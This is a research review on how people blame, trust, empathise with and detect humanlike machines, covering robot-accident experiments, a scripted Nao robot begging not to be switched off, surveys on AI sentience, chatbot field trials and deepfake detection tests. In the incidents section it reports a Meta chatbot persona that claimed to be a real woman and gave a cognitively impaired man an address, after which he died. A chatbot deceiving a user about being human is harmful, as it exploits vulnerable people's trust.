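The researchers wrote 24 short accounts of accidents. In one, a machine is moving a metal rod along a production line when the rod impales a worker in the shoulder. Some participants read that the machine was "an autonomous fabrication robot" and others that it was "a fabrication machine". Across the scenarios, calling the machine an autonomous robot raised blame by 0.29 points on a seven-point scale in one study and 0.35 in another. It also led people to attribute more agency to the machine, but not more capacity to feel, which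 fits the link between agency and blame that Gray and colleagues found.

Since only the wording changed, people can place extra blame on a machine even when it has no face or humanlike body. Calling a company's product an autonomous agent may have a similar effect on how people judge the product's failures.

### Whether blame leaves the people behind the machine

Although a machine cannot suffer from criticism, blaming it could do harm if people then blame its makers and operators less. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) warns that companies could escape blame by attributing failures to their AI "agent".

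*It's the AI's fault, not mine* supports this worry with a correlational study and an experiment based on real-life scenarios. People who saw a mind in an AI system blamed the system more and the company less. The correlation could partly run the other way, because people who already want to excuse a company may be more willing to see a mind in its software, but the experiment makes this less likely to explain the whole result.

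Dawtry and Callan found no such shift. In their first study, they also asked about a manager directly responsible for employees' safety. Calling the machine a robot changed blame for the manager by 0.03 points (confidence interval −0.08 to 0.15). If the extra 0.29 points of blame for the robot had come entirely from the manager, the manager's score would have fallen by far more than the interval's lower limit.

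In another study, Dawtry and Callan had 282 people read about a military robot that fired during a raid in which a girl was fatally wounded. They described the robot as more sophisticated to some of the participants.

| Average blame (1 to 7) | Less sophisticated robot | More sophisticated robot |
|---|---|---|
| Robot | 2.95 | 3.53 |
| Commanding officer | 5.03 | 5.02 |
| Technical operator | 4.90 | 4.73 |

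Only the robot's score changed significantly, and people blamed both humans much more than the robot. But both versions of the robot were humanoid, so the study did not test the effect of appearance, which Dawtry and Callan list as a question for future research. They also did not ask about the manufacturer. They cite research on self-driving cars in which greater autonomy reduced blame for the driver but increased it for the manufacturer, the opposite of what critics fear.

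Recent studies suggest that people also blame the humans involved. In interviews for *Perceptions of AI Bad Behavior* (2025), participants often faulted the user, for example for continuing to argue with a misbehaving AI instead of walking away. Others held the programmer or developer responsible for whatever the AI did.

In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), participants held developers causally responsible even when they thought the AI had played a leading part. Adding a developer to the story lowered participants' ratings of the human user's causal responsibility but barely affected their ratings of the AI's. If this result generalizes, people may divide responsibility among the humans and judge the machine separately.

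A person's rank relative to the machine may also affect how they assign responsibility. *Low-rank human-like agents are trusted more and blamed less in human-autonomy teaming* describes a study in which people worked on a task with a Nao robot as their subordinate, peer or supervisor. They took more responsibility for failure when the robot was a subordinate or peer, but assigned more of it to the robot when it was their supervisor. The same kind of robot filled all three roles, so the difference was an effect of rank.

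How researchers ask about blame may affect whether it appears to shift from one party to another. Dawtry and Callan's participants rated each party separately, so they could blame the robot more without blaming anyone else less. A juror who must divide 100% of the fault can assign more to one party only by assigning less to another.

*Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) has mock jurors divide the fault twice, first with the AI system as one of the parties and then without it. Its benchmark is that the company deploying the AI should take on the AI's whole share. "Blame leakage" is the study's term for departures from this benchmark.

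In a hypothetical case, a juror assigns 15% of the fault to the AI, 45% to the company, 30% to the user and 10% to the victim. If the AI's share all went to the company, the company would have 60%. If the juror instead gave the company 52%, the user 34% and the victim 14%, 8 of the AI's 15 percentage points would go to the user and the victim, 4 to each. In many US states, the victim's compensation falls as the victim's share of the fault rises.

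One participant divided the AI's share of responsibility among the others because "the people and company involved should share that responsibility". The study instead proposes that a company be held responsible for its AI, as it generally is for an employee, and not be allowed to use the system's autonomy as an excuse.

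## Experiments and surveys on minds and moral concern attributed to machines

People who blame a robot treat it as a moral agent, but they may also see it as a moral patient and think kicking it is wrong. Saying so in a questionnaire requires no sacrifice, so the most informative experiments make participants give up money or decide whom to hurt.

### Giving money to a bot

Oudah, Makovi and colleagues (2024), in *Perception of experience influences altruism and perception of agency influences trust*, had 730 people play two games with bots. In the dictator game, the participant decides how much of a sum of money to give the bot. The bot gives nothing back, so the gift measures generosity. In the trust game, as in Schimmelpfennig and colleagues' chatbot study, the money the participant hands over is tripled and the bot can return part of it, so a participant who expects a fair return should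 hand over more.

The bots' pictures ranged from clearly mechanical to fully human. After the games, participants rated how much experience and agency each bot had. Perceived experience correlated almost perfectly with human likeness (r = 0.99). Perceived experience also accounted for 91% of the differences between the pictures in average gifts, while perceived agency accounted for 65% of the differences in the trust game.

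People have more reason to give to something they think can feel, because there is little point in being generous to something that can't enjoy or need anything. In the trust game, participants need a partner with agency, one that can understand the deal and control itself well enough to keep to it.

The percentages are less impressive than they look because they describe differences between the averages for the pictures, not between people, and the reported p-values imply that there were only six pictures. One of the six also fits the theory poorly. People saw more experience in this uncanny picture, which was near the middle of the range, than in the more mechanical one before it, yet they gave it less money. They also saw slightly less agency in it, and the drop in money was larger in the trust game.

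The pictures may also have differed in other ways, such as attractiveness, so Oudah and colleagues ran another experiment with 150 people in which they described the bot's abilities in words. One sentence covered whether the bot could feel pain, and another whether it could plan and control itself. People gave more to bots described as able to feel pain and entrusted more to bots described as able to plan, which is good evidence that these beliefs affect behaviour.

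With these descriptions, whether the bot's picture was mechanical or humanlike made no significant difference. Oudah and colleagues conclude that the text cancelled the effect of the picture. That is plausible, because a face may matter mainly as a clue to what a machine can feel, and the text already gave that information. But 150 people are too few to rule out a modest effect of the picture.

A body may also matter less once people have talked to a machine. In *The effect of conversation on altruism*, Maalouly, Yamazaki and colleagues (2024) had people play the dictator game before and after a conversation with a human, an android called Telenoid or a loudspeaker. People gave more afterwards, and the amounts did not differ significantly between the three partners. However, each partner represented future generations of humans, so participants may have been thinking of those people rather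 than the machine.

### Hurting, rescuing and switching off robots

In Fraune's experiment with the humanoid Nao and the disc-shaped iRobot, 81 students played a price-guessing game in teams of two humans and two robots. After some rounds, they assigned a blast of noise to each of the eight players. They could use each volume only once, so sparing one player meant a louder blast for another. Fraune had told them that the noise was about as unpleasant for the robots as for the humans.

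The students gave softer blasts to their robot teammates than to their human opponents, whether the robots were Naos or discs. The Naos did not get significantly softer blasts than the discs. The humanlike design only narrowed the gap between how students treated robots and humans, and this effect was small compared with the effect of being on the same team. Students may have been showing loyalty in a game more than concern for a robot's feelings.

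People show a clearer preference for humanlike robots when asked which robot they would rescue. In *How anthropomorphism affects empathy toward robots*, Riek, Rabinowitch and colleagues (2008) showed people robots being mistreated and found that viewers felt more empathy for the more human-looking ones. According to Maalouly and colleagues' account, the robots in the film clips ranged from a Roomba-like vacuum cleaner to an android, and viewers were asked which one they would save in an earthquake. They said they would take greater risks for the more humanlike robots. But the risks were hypothetical, and an android also looks more expensive than a vacuum cleaner, which is another reason to save it.

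Physical presence may increase empathy too. A University of Manitoba thesis, *A simulated robot versus a real robot*, examined how people respond when something bad happens to a robot. Robohub reports that people empathised more with a physical robot than with a simulated one.

In Radboud University's *What is the value of a robot life?* (2019), Sari Nijssen and colleagues asked people whether they would sacrifice a robot to save humans. People found the choice harder when they saw the robot as more human. They were less likely to sacrifice it for anonymous people when the researchers described it as a conscious being with thoughts, pain and emotions. Participants who believed that description had a good reason to hesitate, so this result doesn't show that a humanlike body misled them.

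Appearance alone seems to have some effect, at least on adults. In ioplus's *A 'sweet' robot?*, Nijssen reports that adults are more inclined to save a robot that looks human, but that its looks made them distrust it when their own lives were at stake. Children shared more stickers with a robot if they thought it behaved like a human, whatever it looked like.

In the best-known experiment with a physically present robot, Horstmann and colleagues (2018) tested whether a robot's plea would discourage people from switching it off (*Do a robot's social skills and its objection discourage interactants from switching the robot off?*). Eighty-five people, nearly all students, spent about ten minutes with a Nao robot, planning a week's activities and answering questions such as whether they preferred pizza or pasta. The robot joked and talked about itself with some people and kept to the task with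 others. A voice over the loudspeaker then told participants they could switch the robot off if they liked.

The robot begged 43 participants not to switch it off and told them it was scared. Thirteen of them left it on, compared with one of the 42 who heard no plea. Eight of the 14 who left it on said they felt sorry for it, and six said they didn't want to act against its will. Others gave reasons that had nothing to do with the robot's welfare, such as curiosity or fear of doing something wrong.

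The robot's friendly manner did not significantly affect whether people switched it off. Among people who switched the robot off despite its plea, those who had interacted with a businesslike robot hesitated longer than those who had interacted with a friendly one (14 seconds on average, against 6). Horstmann and colleagues suggest that the businesslike robot's sudden show of emotion surprised people.

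The plea had a large effect, but most people still switched the robot off, and participants lost nothing by leaving it on. People may also have granted the robot's request out of politeness, as they did when a robot asked them to put books in the bin. Every participant met a Nao robot, so the experiment can't show whether the same words from a box would have worked as well.

### How a body compares with other features

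These experiments changed only one or two features at a time, so they don't show how much a body matters compared with, for example, an ability to express emotion. *Which Artificial Intelligences Do People Care About Most?* (Ladak, Harris and Anthis, 2024) compared 11 features in a conjoint experiment. Each of the 1,163 American participants read 13 pairs of descriptions of artificial beings and chose which being in each pair it would be more morally wrong to harm.

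Each participant saw seven of the 11 features, with the details varying at random. One being might have a humanlike body and express no emotion, while the other had no body and expressed a lot of emotion. Because the details were random, beings with a humanlike body and beings with no body were alike on average in every other respect, so any difference in how often people chose them must come from the body. If, for example, people chose 58% of the beings with a humanlike body and 42% of those with no body, the effect would be 16 percentage points.

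| Feature | Compared with | Effect on the chance that people chose the being (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Acts on moral judgments to a great extent | Not at all | 23.7 |
| Expresses emotions to a great extent | Not at all | 22.1 |
| Recognises emotions to a great extent | Not at all | 18.4 |
| Cooperates with humans to a great extent | Not at all | 17.6 |
| Humanlike body | No body | 15.9 |
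| Tries to avoid damage to a great extent | Not at all | 12.2 |
| Social companionship as its purpose | Entertainment | 11.5 |
| Communicates in human language to a great extent | Not at all | 11.3 |
| Autonomous to a great extent | Not at all | 10.6 |
| Complex program to a great extent | Not at all | 9.1 |
| Uses intelligence to a great extent | Somewhat | 8.4 |
| Robot-like body | No body | 6.6 |

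A humanlike body ranked fifth, though its effect did not differ significantly from those of recognising emotions and cooperating. Comparing it with no body overstates the importance of human likeness, because even a robot-like body raised the chance of being chosen by 6.6 points. The human shape added another 9.3 points, about as much as a complex program did.

The strong effect of moral judgment is surprising because people in Gray and colleagues' survey of 13 characters were reluctant to harm those that could feel, and moral judgment looks more like a sign of agency than of feeling. Ladak and colleagues suggest that people see AI as a threat and therefore reserve their concern for machines with good intentions. Alternatively, participants may have assumed that anything able to judge right and wrong can also feel.

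Ladak and colleagues doubt that the body had its effect by making people see a mind, because the descriptions included more direct signs of one, such as expressing emotion. They suggest that people may favour things that look like themselves. But each participant saw only seven of the features, so some may have used the body to guess the ones they weren't shown.

The method ranks features but does not measure how much people care, because even someone who thinks it is fine to harm any machine had to pick one of the two. Participants read the words "human-like physical body" but did not see one. The experiment did not test voice, since a text chatbot can also communicate in human language, and none of the other experiments on moral concern isolated the effect of voice.

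### Surveys

Surveys measure more directly whether people think AI systems have minds. For *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025) surveyed 825 American adults and 582 AI researchers in May 2024. They defined subjective experience as perceiving or feeling things from a point of view of one's own. The median member of the public put the chance that any AI system already had it at 5%, and the median researcher at 1%. The averages were higher (16% and 12%) because some people gave much higher figures. For 2100, the medians were 60% for the public and 70% for researchers.

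The AI, Morality, and Sentience survey series asks Americans whether sentient robots or AIs already exist. *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2026) reports results from late 2024 for two groups, a nationally representative sample and people recruited through Prolific, a website that many researchers use to find participants.

| Answer | National sample (1,099 people) | Prolific sample (1,510 people) |
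|---|---|---|
| Sentient robots or AIs exist | 17% | 11% |
| They don't exist | 45% | 64% |
| Not sure | 38% | 25% |
| Supports a ban on developing sentient AI | 66% | 57% |

The Prolific sample had more experience with AI and showed less moral concern for it. Differences in age, politics and experience explained little of the gap in concern. Experiments that recruit through Prolific, such as Ladak and colleagues' conjoint experiment, may therefore understate the wider public's concern. Support for a ban is harder to interpret, because people may want to protect AI from suffering or to protect humans from AI.

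Most people don't think even a sentient AI should have the same protection as a person. Dreksler and colleagues asked about systems that respondents were confident had subjective experience. More people agreed than disagreed that such systems deserved respect, legal protection and the kind of care people give pets, but support was lowest for rights such as voting. Support for protecting the systems' welfare was far lower than for animals and closer to the level for businesses. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans, 2026) describes earlier survey research in which people placed AI systems within a fairly narrow band of the range of mind and moral status from rocks to humans.

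The typical member of the public wanted to be 67% confident that a system had subjective experience before giving it any moral consideration. In 2024, the median estimate of that likelihood was 5%, so most people were probably far from that threshold. Opinions may have changed since then, as AI systems have improved a great deal. *The Rise of AI Companions* (Rainie and Husser, 2026) found in a May 2026 poll that 27% of American adults online use AI for emotional or social purposes.

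### What a rating of consciousness means

These figures are far below the 75% of people in the ten-country chatbot study who rated a chatbot conscious. The samples, dates and questions all differ. Dreksler and colleagues defined the term and asked for a probability, whereas people using a scale rate how conscious something is and decide for themselves what the word means.

*AI and Consciousness* (2026) describes research from 2023 in which most people attributed some consciousness to both the language model GPT-3 and a robot vacuum cleaner. Someone who rates a vacuum cleaner two out of ten for consciousness may think that it feels something, but they may also mean that it detects furniture, that they are 20% sure it is conscious, or that zero seems too definite. If they thought it could suffer, one would expect them to worry when it got stuck.

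General questions also leave it unclear which machines people have in mind. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* found in February 2026 that 29% of Americans first thought of chatbots when they thought of AI, while 8% thought of robots and science fiction. Some of the 17% who said sentient AI exists may have been thinking of a secret laboratory robot rather than the chatbot on their phone. Even a specific statement can be ambiguous. Rainie and Husser asked AI users whether AI "cares about my well-being", and a person could agree just because its answers are considerate.

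Behaviour is also imperfect evidence of belief, since someone can leave a robot switched on without believing that it is afraid. The evidence is stronger when a person both says that a machine can feel and gives something up to spare it.

### Over-attribution and under-attribution

Experts disagree about whether AI systems are conscious, so these responses can't yet be judged right or wrong. ScienceAlert's *Is AI Conscious?* (2026) reports that the biologist Richard Dawkins has suggested that the chatbot Claude may be conscious. Sandle (2026), in *Is artificial intelligence conscious?*, reports that the philosopher Thomas Nagel dismisses the possibility of conscious chatbots, and that Claude's developer, Anthropic, is introducing safeguards against abusive treatment of its models. Hoel and Aguirre (2026), in *The Rights Monster*, argue that the architecture of current neural networks makes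 consciousness unlikely in them, though they don't rule out artificial consciousness in general.

Horstmann and colleagues scripted the Nao robot's plea not to be switched off, and a hidden experimenter controlled the robot, so its words were no evidence that it was afraid. Anyone who left it on because they believed it was scared was over-attributing feelings to it. It is harder to say this about someone who believes a chatbot's unscripted plea, although the chatbot may only be imitating the human writing it learned from.

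People can also be inconsistent. Suppose they think it wrong to delete a program that speaks through a humanlike face but acceptable to delete the same program without the face. Unless the face itself matters morally, at least one of these judgments is mistaken. They may be attributing too much feeling to the version with the face or too little to the version without it.

Dreksler and colleagues count both too much and too little moral concern for machines as risks. A simple program in an android's body could attract concern it doesn't deserve, while a system that could suffer might get too little because it runs on a rack of servers. The conjoint experiment suggests the second worry is reasonable, since people were less likely to protect a being with no body than an otherwise similar one with a human shape. Ladak and colleagues cite a proposal that designers should match a machine's appearance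 to its true moral status, but designers would need to know what that status is.

Under-attribution may be easier to correct than the conjoint result implies. In Oudah and colleagues' second experiment with the two games, people gave more to a bot they were told could feel pain, and whether it looked mechanical or humanlike made no significant difference. The researchers could tell participants what the bot felt, but experts don't agree on what to tell people about real AI systems.

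## Evidence from deployed systems: field trials, usage data and incidents

Most of the experiments so far were short, and participants had little to lose. Outside the laboratory, people may talk to the same chatbot every day, or deal with an artificial voice that affects whether they get a job. Studies of such use are closer to the situations that worry critics of humanlike design. But a real product combines its voice or face with many other features, so it is harder to tell what caused a result.

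### Four weeks with a chatbot

The strongest study of everyday use is a randomized trial by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025). Over four weeks, 981 people exchanged more than 300,000 messages with ChatGPT. The researchers randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive, engaging voice, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations.

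The trial's four outcomes were loneliness, time spent with real people, emotional dependence on the chatbot, and problematic use, such as compulsive use. None of them measures over-trust, because someone can depend on a chatbot for company without believing its medical advice.

In the March 2025 version of the paper, people who used a voice appeared to end up less lonely and less dependent than people who typed, but this advantage shrank among heavy users, especially with the neutral voice. The abstract of the revised version, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, reports no significant effects of either voice or conversation type. Claims that the trial shows voice protects people from loneliness, or harms them, therefore rely on a result that the researchers no longer report in the abstract.

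The null result makes a large average effect of voice over four weeks unlikely. If the three groups were the same size, a simple comparison of two of them would have had an 80% chance of detecting an effect of about d = 0.22, so the trial could easily have missed a smaller one. A chatbot's voice might also matter more over several years, or to people who chose it themselves.

Both versions report that people who used the chatbot more had worse outcomes. This finding made headlines, but the researchers did not randomize the amount of use, so loneliness may have led people to talk more. The MIT Media Lab's *ChatGPT may be making us lonelier* acknowledges that the cause could run in either direction. PsyPost's *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* describes an observational study that followed people over time and found signs of effects in both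 directions, though it relied on self-reports.

The same problem affects the earlier finding about heavy users of the neutral voice. Suppose most people find a neutral voice dull and soon stop using it, while very lonely people carry on. The heavy users of that voice would then be lonelier than the heavy users of text, even if neither format had affected anyone's loneliness. Random assignment makes the groups as a whole comparable, but not the heaviest users within them.

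People who trusted the chatbot more and found it more socially attractive also showed more emotional dependence and problematic use. This is a correlation across users, so it doesn't establish that a likeable, humanlike chatbot encourages dependence, though it is consistent with that idea. The trial's attempt to change how humanlike the chatbot sounded had no significant effect on dependence.

In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) randomly assigned 183 people to spend ten minutes a day for three weeks either chatting by text with a companion chatbot or, as a control, playing word games. On average, the chatbot had no significant effect on people's social lives. People who wanted more social connection tended to see the chatbot as more humanlike, and those who saw it as more humanlike reported larger effects on their relationships.

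Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo's theory predicts the first half of that pattern. The second half is less certain because feeling that the chatbot had changed their lives may have led people to see it as more human. With about 90 people per group, the study could also have missed effects smaller than about d = 0.4.

### What OpenAI has reported about its users

Before the trial, OpenAI warned in its 2024 system card for GPT-4o, a safety report, that a humanlike voice could make users trust false answers more and become attached to the model. Its evidence for attachment was informal. Some early testers had used language that suggested a bond, such as saying it was their last day together. People also say such things to cars and houses, so these remarks show little more than that the concern is reasonable.

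OpenAI later looked for signs of attachment on a much larger scale. *Investigating affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* reports automated checks for emotional language in more than 4 million conversations, with a focus on voice mode, and a survey of more than 4,000 users. According to the MIT Media Lab, only a small number of people relied on ChatGPT for emotional support, but they were among its heaviest users.

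An average over all users would hide such a group. If one user in a hundred became seriously dependent on a voice and the rest were unaffected, a trial with 327 people per format would have about three dependent users in each voice group, and their scores would barely move the mean. Researchers can find these people in the usage data, but can't use it to show that the voice made them dependent, because users choose whether to talk or type. None of these studies gave the chatbot a face, so they also provide little evidence about animated companions.

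### Voices and avatars that sell

Some companies have run large experiments on whether their customers buy. These experiments measure behaviour, which most laboratory studies of trust did not.

The clearest test of a single humanlike cue comes from YunYou Freight, a Chinese truck-sharing platform that uses a voice chatbot to phone drivers and offer them loads. Xu, Dai and Yan (2026), in *Identity Disclosure and Anthropomorphism in Voice Chatbot Design*, randomly assigned 11,000 drivers to different versions of the call. When the chatbot used interjections and filler words, drivers were more likely to respond, talked for longer and were more likely to say they would take the order. The improvements ranged from about 5.6% to 26.9%.

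The filler words reduced the drop in response rates when the chatbot disclosed what it was, so their effect is unlikely to come only from drivers thinking a person was calling. Xu, Dai and Yan suggest that the cues increased trust. The cues may also have made the call easier to follow or less tedious. Or the longer calls may reflect engagement without extra trust, as in Schimmelpfennig and colleagues' study of text chatbots.

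A driver who stays on the line because of the chatbot's filler words gains if the trip pays well and loses by accepting a poor one. The published results don't separate these cases, so they don't show whether drivers trusted the chatbot too much.

*The AI Voice Assortment Problem* (Jia, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports a field experiment on sales calls in which gentle and stern artificial voices persuaded customers better than coquettish ones. The apparent age of the voice made no overall difference, and its gender mattered only in combination with its tone. The effects also varied with the customer's gender, the price of the product, the city and the day of the week, though some of these differences may be due to chance. These comparisons are between artificial voices, so they don't show how a voice compares with text.

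Avatars have had less success than voices. Online shops in China use digital streamers, which are avatars with humanlike faces and voices that present products in live video. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Powered Digital Streamers in Online Retail*, compared sales with and without digital streamers, then ran a randomized field experiment on ways to improve them. According to UBC Sauder's *AI salespeople aren't better than humans …yet* (2025), human presenters sold significantly more than the avatars, which did only marginally better than no presenter.

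Avatars that looked, spoke and behaved more like people did better, but their looks may not have been the most useful thing to improve. One of the researchers told UBC News (2025) that the avatars did not increase sales unless the company improved how they interacted with customers, and the study identified timely interaction as a key to sales. A shopper who gets an answer about a coat's fit has a better reason to buy it, however the avatar looks. Roesler and her co-authors found much the same with robots.

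A famous face may have a different effect. *Digital humans show future of livestreaming e-commerce* (Fan, 2025) describes a stream presented by two avatars, one of them a digital replica of Luo Yonghao, a Chinese entrepreneur and online celebrity. In just over six hours, the stream drew more than 13 million views and sold goods worth over 55 million yuan ($7.7 million). Luo's fame probably explains much of this, which would fit the experiments with Hugh Jackman's replica. But nobody ran the same stream with an unknown avatar, or with only Luo's name and a list of discounts, so we can't attribute the sales to his face.

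### Job interviews by an artificial voice

The largest of these experiments tested an AI voice in job interviews. Jabarian and Henkel (2025), in *Voice AI in Firms*, worked with a recruitment firm that was filling entry-level customer service jobs in the Philippines. They randomly assigned applicants to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI voice called Anna AI, or a choice between the two. Anna AI disclosed at the start that it was an AI. Human recruiters then reviewed every interview and decided whom to hire. The main comparison covers 53,660 applications, according to *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026).

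| Outcome | Human interviewer | AI interviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants offered a job | 8.70% | 9.73% |
| Interviews that were comprehensive | 39% | 42% |
| Surveyed applicants who reported gender discrimination | 5.98% | 3.30% |

The AI interviews led to about one more job offer per 100 applicants. Applicants in the AI-interview group were also 18% more likely to start a job and 17% more likely to stay for at least a month. The firm's recruiters had predicted that the AI would do worse.

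Applicants rated the AI interviews as significantly less natural than the human ones, but they were about as likely to recommend the firm and accept its offers. The 2026 version of *Voice AI in Firms* attributes the better results to consistency, because the AI covered the required topics more evenly than the recruiters while still adapting to each applicant. This explanation is based on patterns in the transcripts that the researchers did not vary at random, and it does not depend on the voice sounding human. The researchers did not compare the spoken interview with a written one.

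When applicants could choose their interviewer, 78% picked the AI. Trust may explain this, but Chicago Booth, where Jabarian works, also lists convenience as a possible reason, since the AI was always available. Applicants with lower test scores were more likely to choose the AI. They may have expected it to be gentler, or found it less embarrassing to do badly in front of a machine. Of the applicants assigned to the AI, 5% ended the interview because they didn't want to talk to one.

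Refusal was much higher in *Better Together* (2025), where 75% of the candidates whom a recruitment platform invited to an AI interview did not complete it. The interview was an extra step in the application, and completing it seemed to depend mostly on how much people wanted a job. Many might also have skipped an extra interview with a human, so the figure doesn't show that they disliked AI.

The recruiters had the most opportunity to over-trust Anna AI because they relied on the information it had collected. They gave higher interview scores to the applicants it had interviewed, but showed the opposite of deference by giving those scores less weight in their decisions and relying more on a language test. However, Anna AI made no recommendations about applicants that the recruiters could have deferred to.

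### Promises to a machine

Unlike applicants, who want the interview to go well, people called by debt collectors are being asked to do something they would rather not do. An artificial voice did clearly worse than a person at persuading them. Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Good is AI at Twisting Arms?*, studied a Chinese lender whose AI callers had a synthetic voice that borrowers could easily recognise as not human.

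The lender left nearly all debts of up to 300 yuan (about $42) to the AI and passed larger ones to people within six days. Choi and colleagues could therefore compare borrowers just below the limit with borrowers just above it, who were otherwise much alike. After a month, the AI had collected 9 percentage points less of the overdue amount, and after a year it was still about 5 points behind.

For some larger debts, the lender randomly assigned either the AI or people to make the calls during the first few days. By day five, the AI was 12 points behind. People then took over its cases and closed most of the gap, but it was still 0.8 points on day 30 and barely shrank over the following 11 months. Borrowers whom the AI had called were also 1 to 2 percentage points more likely to pay late in each of the next 12 months.

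The phone records suggest why. In the first call that a borrower answered, the share who promised to pay was 21 percentage points lower when the caller was the AI, and those who did promise were less likely to keep their word. Choi and colleagues suggest that people feel less obliged to a machine. The result agrees with the laboratory studies that Zhou and colleagues reviewed, and it counts against the strongest form of the social-actors theory.

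The problem may have been the AI's limited conversational ability rather than its voice. Borrowers were no more likely to hang up on the AI than on a human caller in the first ten seconds, when they would have noticed how it sounded. But the AI's conversations were 31 seconds shorter on average, and its script sorted everything a borrower said into seven categories, whereas a person can bargain, sympathise or see through an excuse. To measure the effect of a humanlike voice, the lender would have had to use the same script with two different voices.

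The calls also date from 2021 to 2023, and current systems converse far better. Even older AI callers did not always do worse than people. In *Machines vs. Humans*, an earlier experiment on sales calls, chatbots that did not identify themselves as chatbots sold as much as proficient workers. Choi and colleagues point out that those customers were hearing an attractive offer, not a demand for money.

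If a more human voice does make promises feel more binding, lenders will want one, and borrowers who owe the money may be no worse off for keeping their word. The danger is that people will also give in to mistaken demands. Futurism reports that one start-up, Altur, places more than 2.5 million debt calls a month with AI agents, and describes a man who got an AI call about a debt he knew he had already settled. He drew the bot into a role-play until it transferred him to a person, who confirmed that he owed nothing. Someone with worse records might have paid. None of these field studies tested whether a more humanlike voice makes people more likely to give in to a mistaken demand.

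### A death and a fraud

Individual cases can show that a harm is possible and how severe it can be, but not how common it is, because nobody knows how many similar conversations ended without incident. News outlets also tend to report unusual events, such as deaths, rather than uneventful chats, and a company that loses money to a fake voice may not disclose it.

In March 2025 a 76-year-old man from New Jersey died after a fall on his way to meet "Big sis Billie", a chatbot persona that Meta offered on its Messenger app. Reuters reported that he had been cognitively impaired since a stroke. The chatbot had flirted with him, assured him that it was a real woman and given him an address in New York.

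This is a clear case of harm from a machine that passed for a person, and no experiment could ethically reproduce it. It also suggests a gap in the laboratory evidence, since studies of students and online volunteers include few people with cognitive impairments. But the case provides little evidence about the effects of faces or voices. The conversation was in writing, and although the persona had a woman's name and picture, the chatbot's messages probably mattered more. A false claim to be real and an invitation to visit give someone a reason to travel that a picture alone does not.

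In the best-known fraud with digital replicas, an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong transferred roughly $25 million to criminals in 2024 after a video call with faked versions of the firm's chief financial officer and other colleagues. The employee had reportedly been suspicious of an earlier message until the call, which suggests that the familiar faces and voices were more convincing than the message alone.

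The employee in this fraud thought he was following instructions from the chief financial officer, which he would normally have been right to do. Trusting AI less would have protected him only if he had also suspected that he was looking at an AI, so the case is a poor example of people trusting AI too much, although critics sometimes cite it as one. The man in New Jersey may have made a similar mistake, since the chatbot had told him it was human. In both cases, the harm depended more on whether people can tell that they are dealing with a machine than on how they respond to one with a human face.

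## Perception tests: whether people can tell synthetic people from real ones

The man in New Jersey and the employee in Hong Kong both believed they were dealing with a real person. To find out how easily people make this mistake, researchers mix real faces, voices or videos with synthetic ones and ask participants which are which. Published results range from little better than guessing to 85% correct. Much of this range comes from differences between the tests. A single percentage can also mislead because it doesn't show how often participants missed a fake and how often they doubted a real person.

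### Sensitivity and bias

Suppose two viewers each judge 100 fake clips and 100 real ones. The first calls most clips fake, so she catches 90 of the fakes but also mislabels 80 of the real clips. The second catches only 60 fakes but mislabels just 20 real clips. The second viewer is more accurate overall, with 140 of the 200 clips right compared with 110 for the first, but counting only the fakes caught would rank the first viewer higher.

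Perception researchers measure sensitivity with d′, the statistic that Carter and colleagues used to see how well students told right advice from wrong:

d′ = z(hits) − z(false alarms)

Hits are the share of fakes that a viewer calls fake, and false alarms are the share of real clips that the viewer calls fake. The function z converts a share into a position on the normal curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. The first viewer's d′ is 1.28 − 0.84, or 0.44, and the second's is 0.25 − (−0.84), or 1.09. Someone who can't tell fakes from real clips calls both fake equally often and scores 0.

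The two viewers also differ in response bias. The first leans strongly towards "fake" and the second slightly towards "real". A bias towards "fake" may be reasonable for a bank clerk who handles large transfers, but a juror who doubts every recording will ignore good evidence.

The d′ values below are calculated from published percentages, not reported by the researchers. Because they pool many people's answers, they tend to be slightly lower than a typical individual's d′.

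### Silent video

Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues (2026), in *DF26*, tested student volunteers, mostly from technical universities. They recorded 232 sessions, which they estimate came from about 118 people. In each session, a student watched 30 silent five-second clips of someone speaking, for example in a studio interview, and marked each one as real or fake. Half of the clips were fake, but the students didn't know the proportion.

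A third of the fakes came from seven recent video generators, which created the whole scene. The rest came from two existing collections, CelebDF++ and DeepSpeak v2, in which software had mostly swapped or animated a face.

| Source of the fakes | Fakes caught | Real clips called fake | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebDF++ | 74.5% | 24.5% | 1.35 |
| DeepSpeak v2 | 69.8% | 27.2% | 1.13 |
| Recent generators, all clips | 52.6% | 24.0% | 0.77 |
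| Recent generators, hardest clips | 25.2% | 24.0% | 0.04 |

The students missed more of the new fakes because those were harder to recognise. They had not become more trusting, since they doubted real clips about equally often in all three collections.

Across all the clips, the students in Shykula and colleagues' study did better than chance at telling fake from real. They called 52.6% of the fake clips fake, but only 24% of the real ones. If they had seen no difference, the two shares would have been about the same. With equal numbers of real and fake clips, they would be right about 64% of the time. Shykula and colleagues describe 52.6% as near chance and gave their paper the subtitle "We Cannot Tell Fake From Real Anymore". This is too pessimistic for the clips as a whole, because guessing would catch half the fakes only if the students called half of all clips fake.

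The subtitle does fit the hardest clips, which came from Lightricks's LTX 2.3 model. The researchers point out that students called these clips fake about as often as they called real clips fake. The d′ estimate is based on only 107 judgments, so the true value could plausibly be as high as 0.3, but even then viewers would be only slightly better than chance at telling these clips from real ones.

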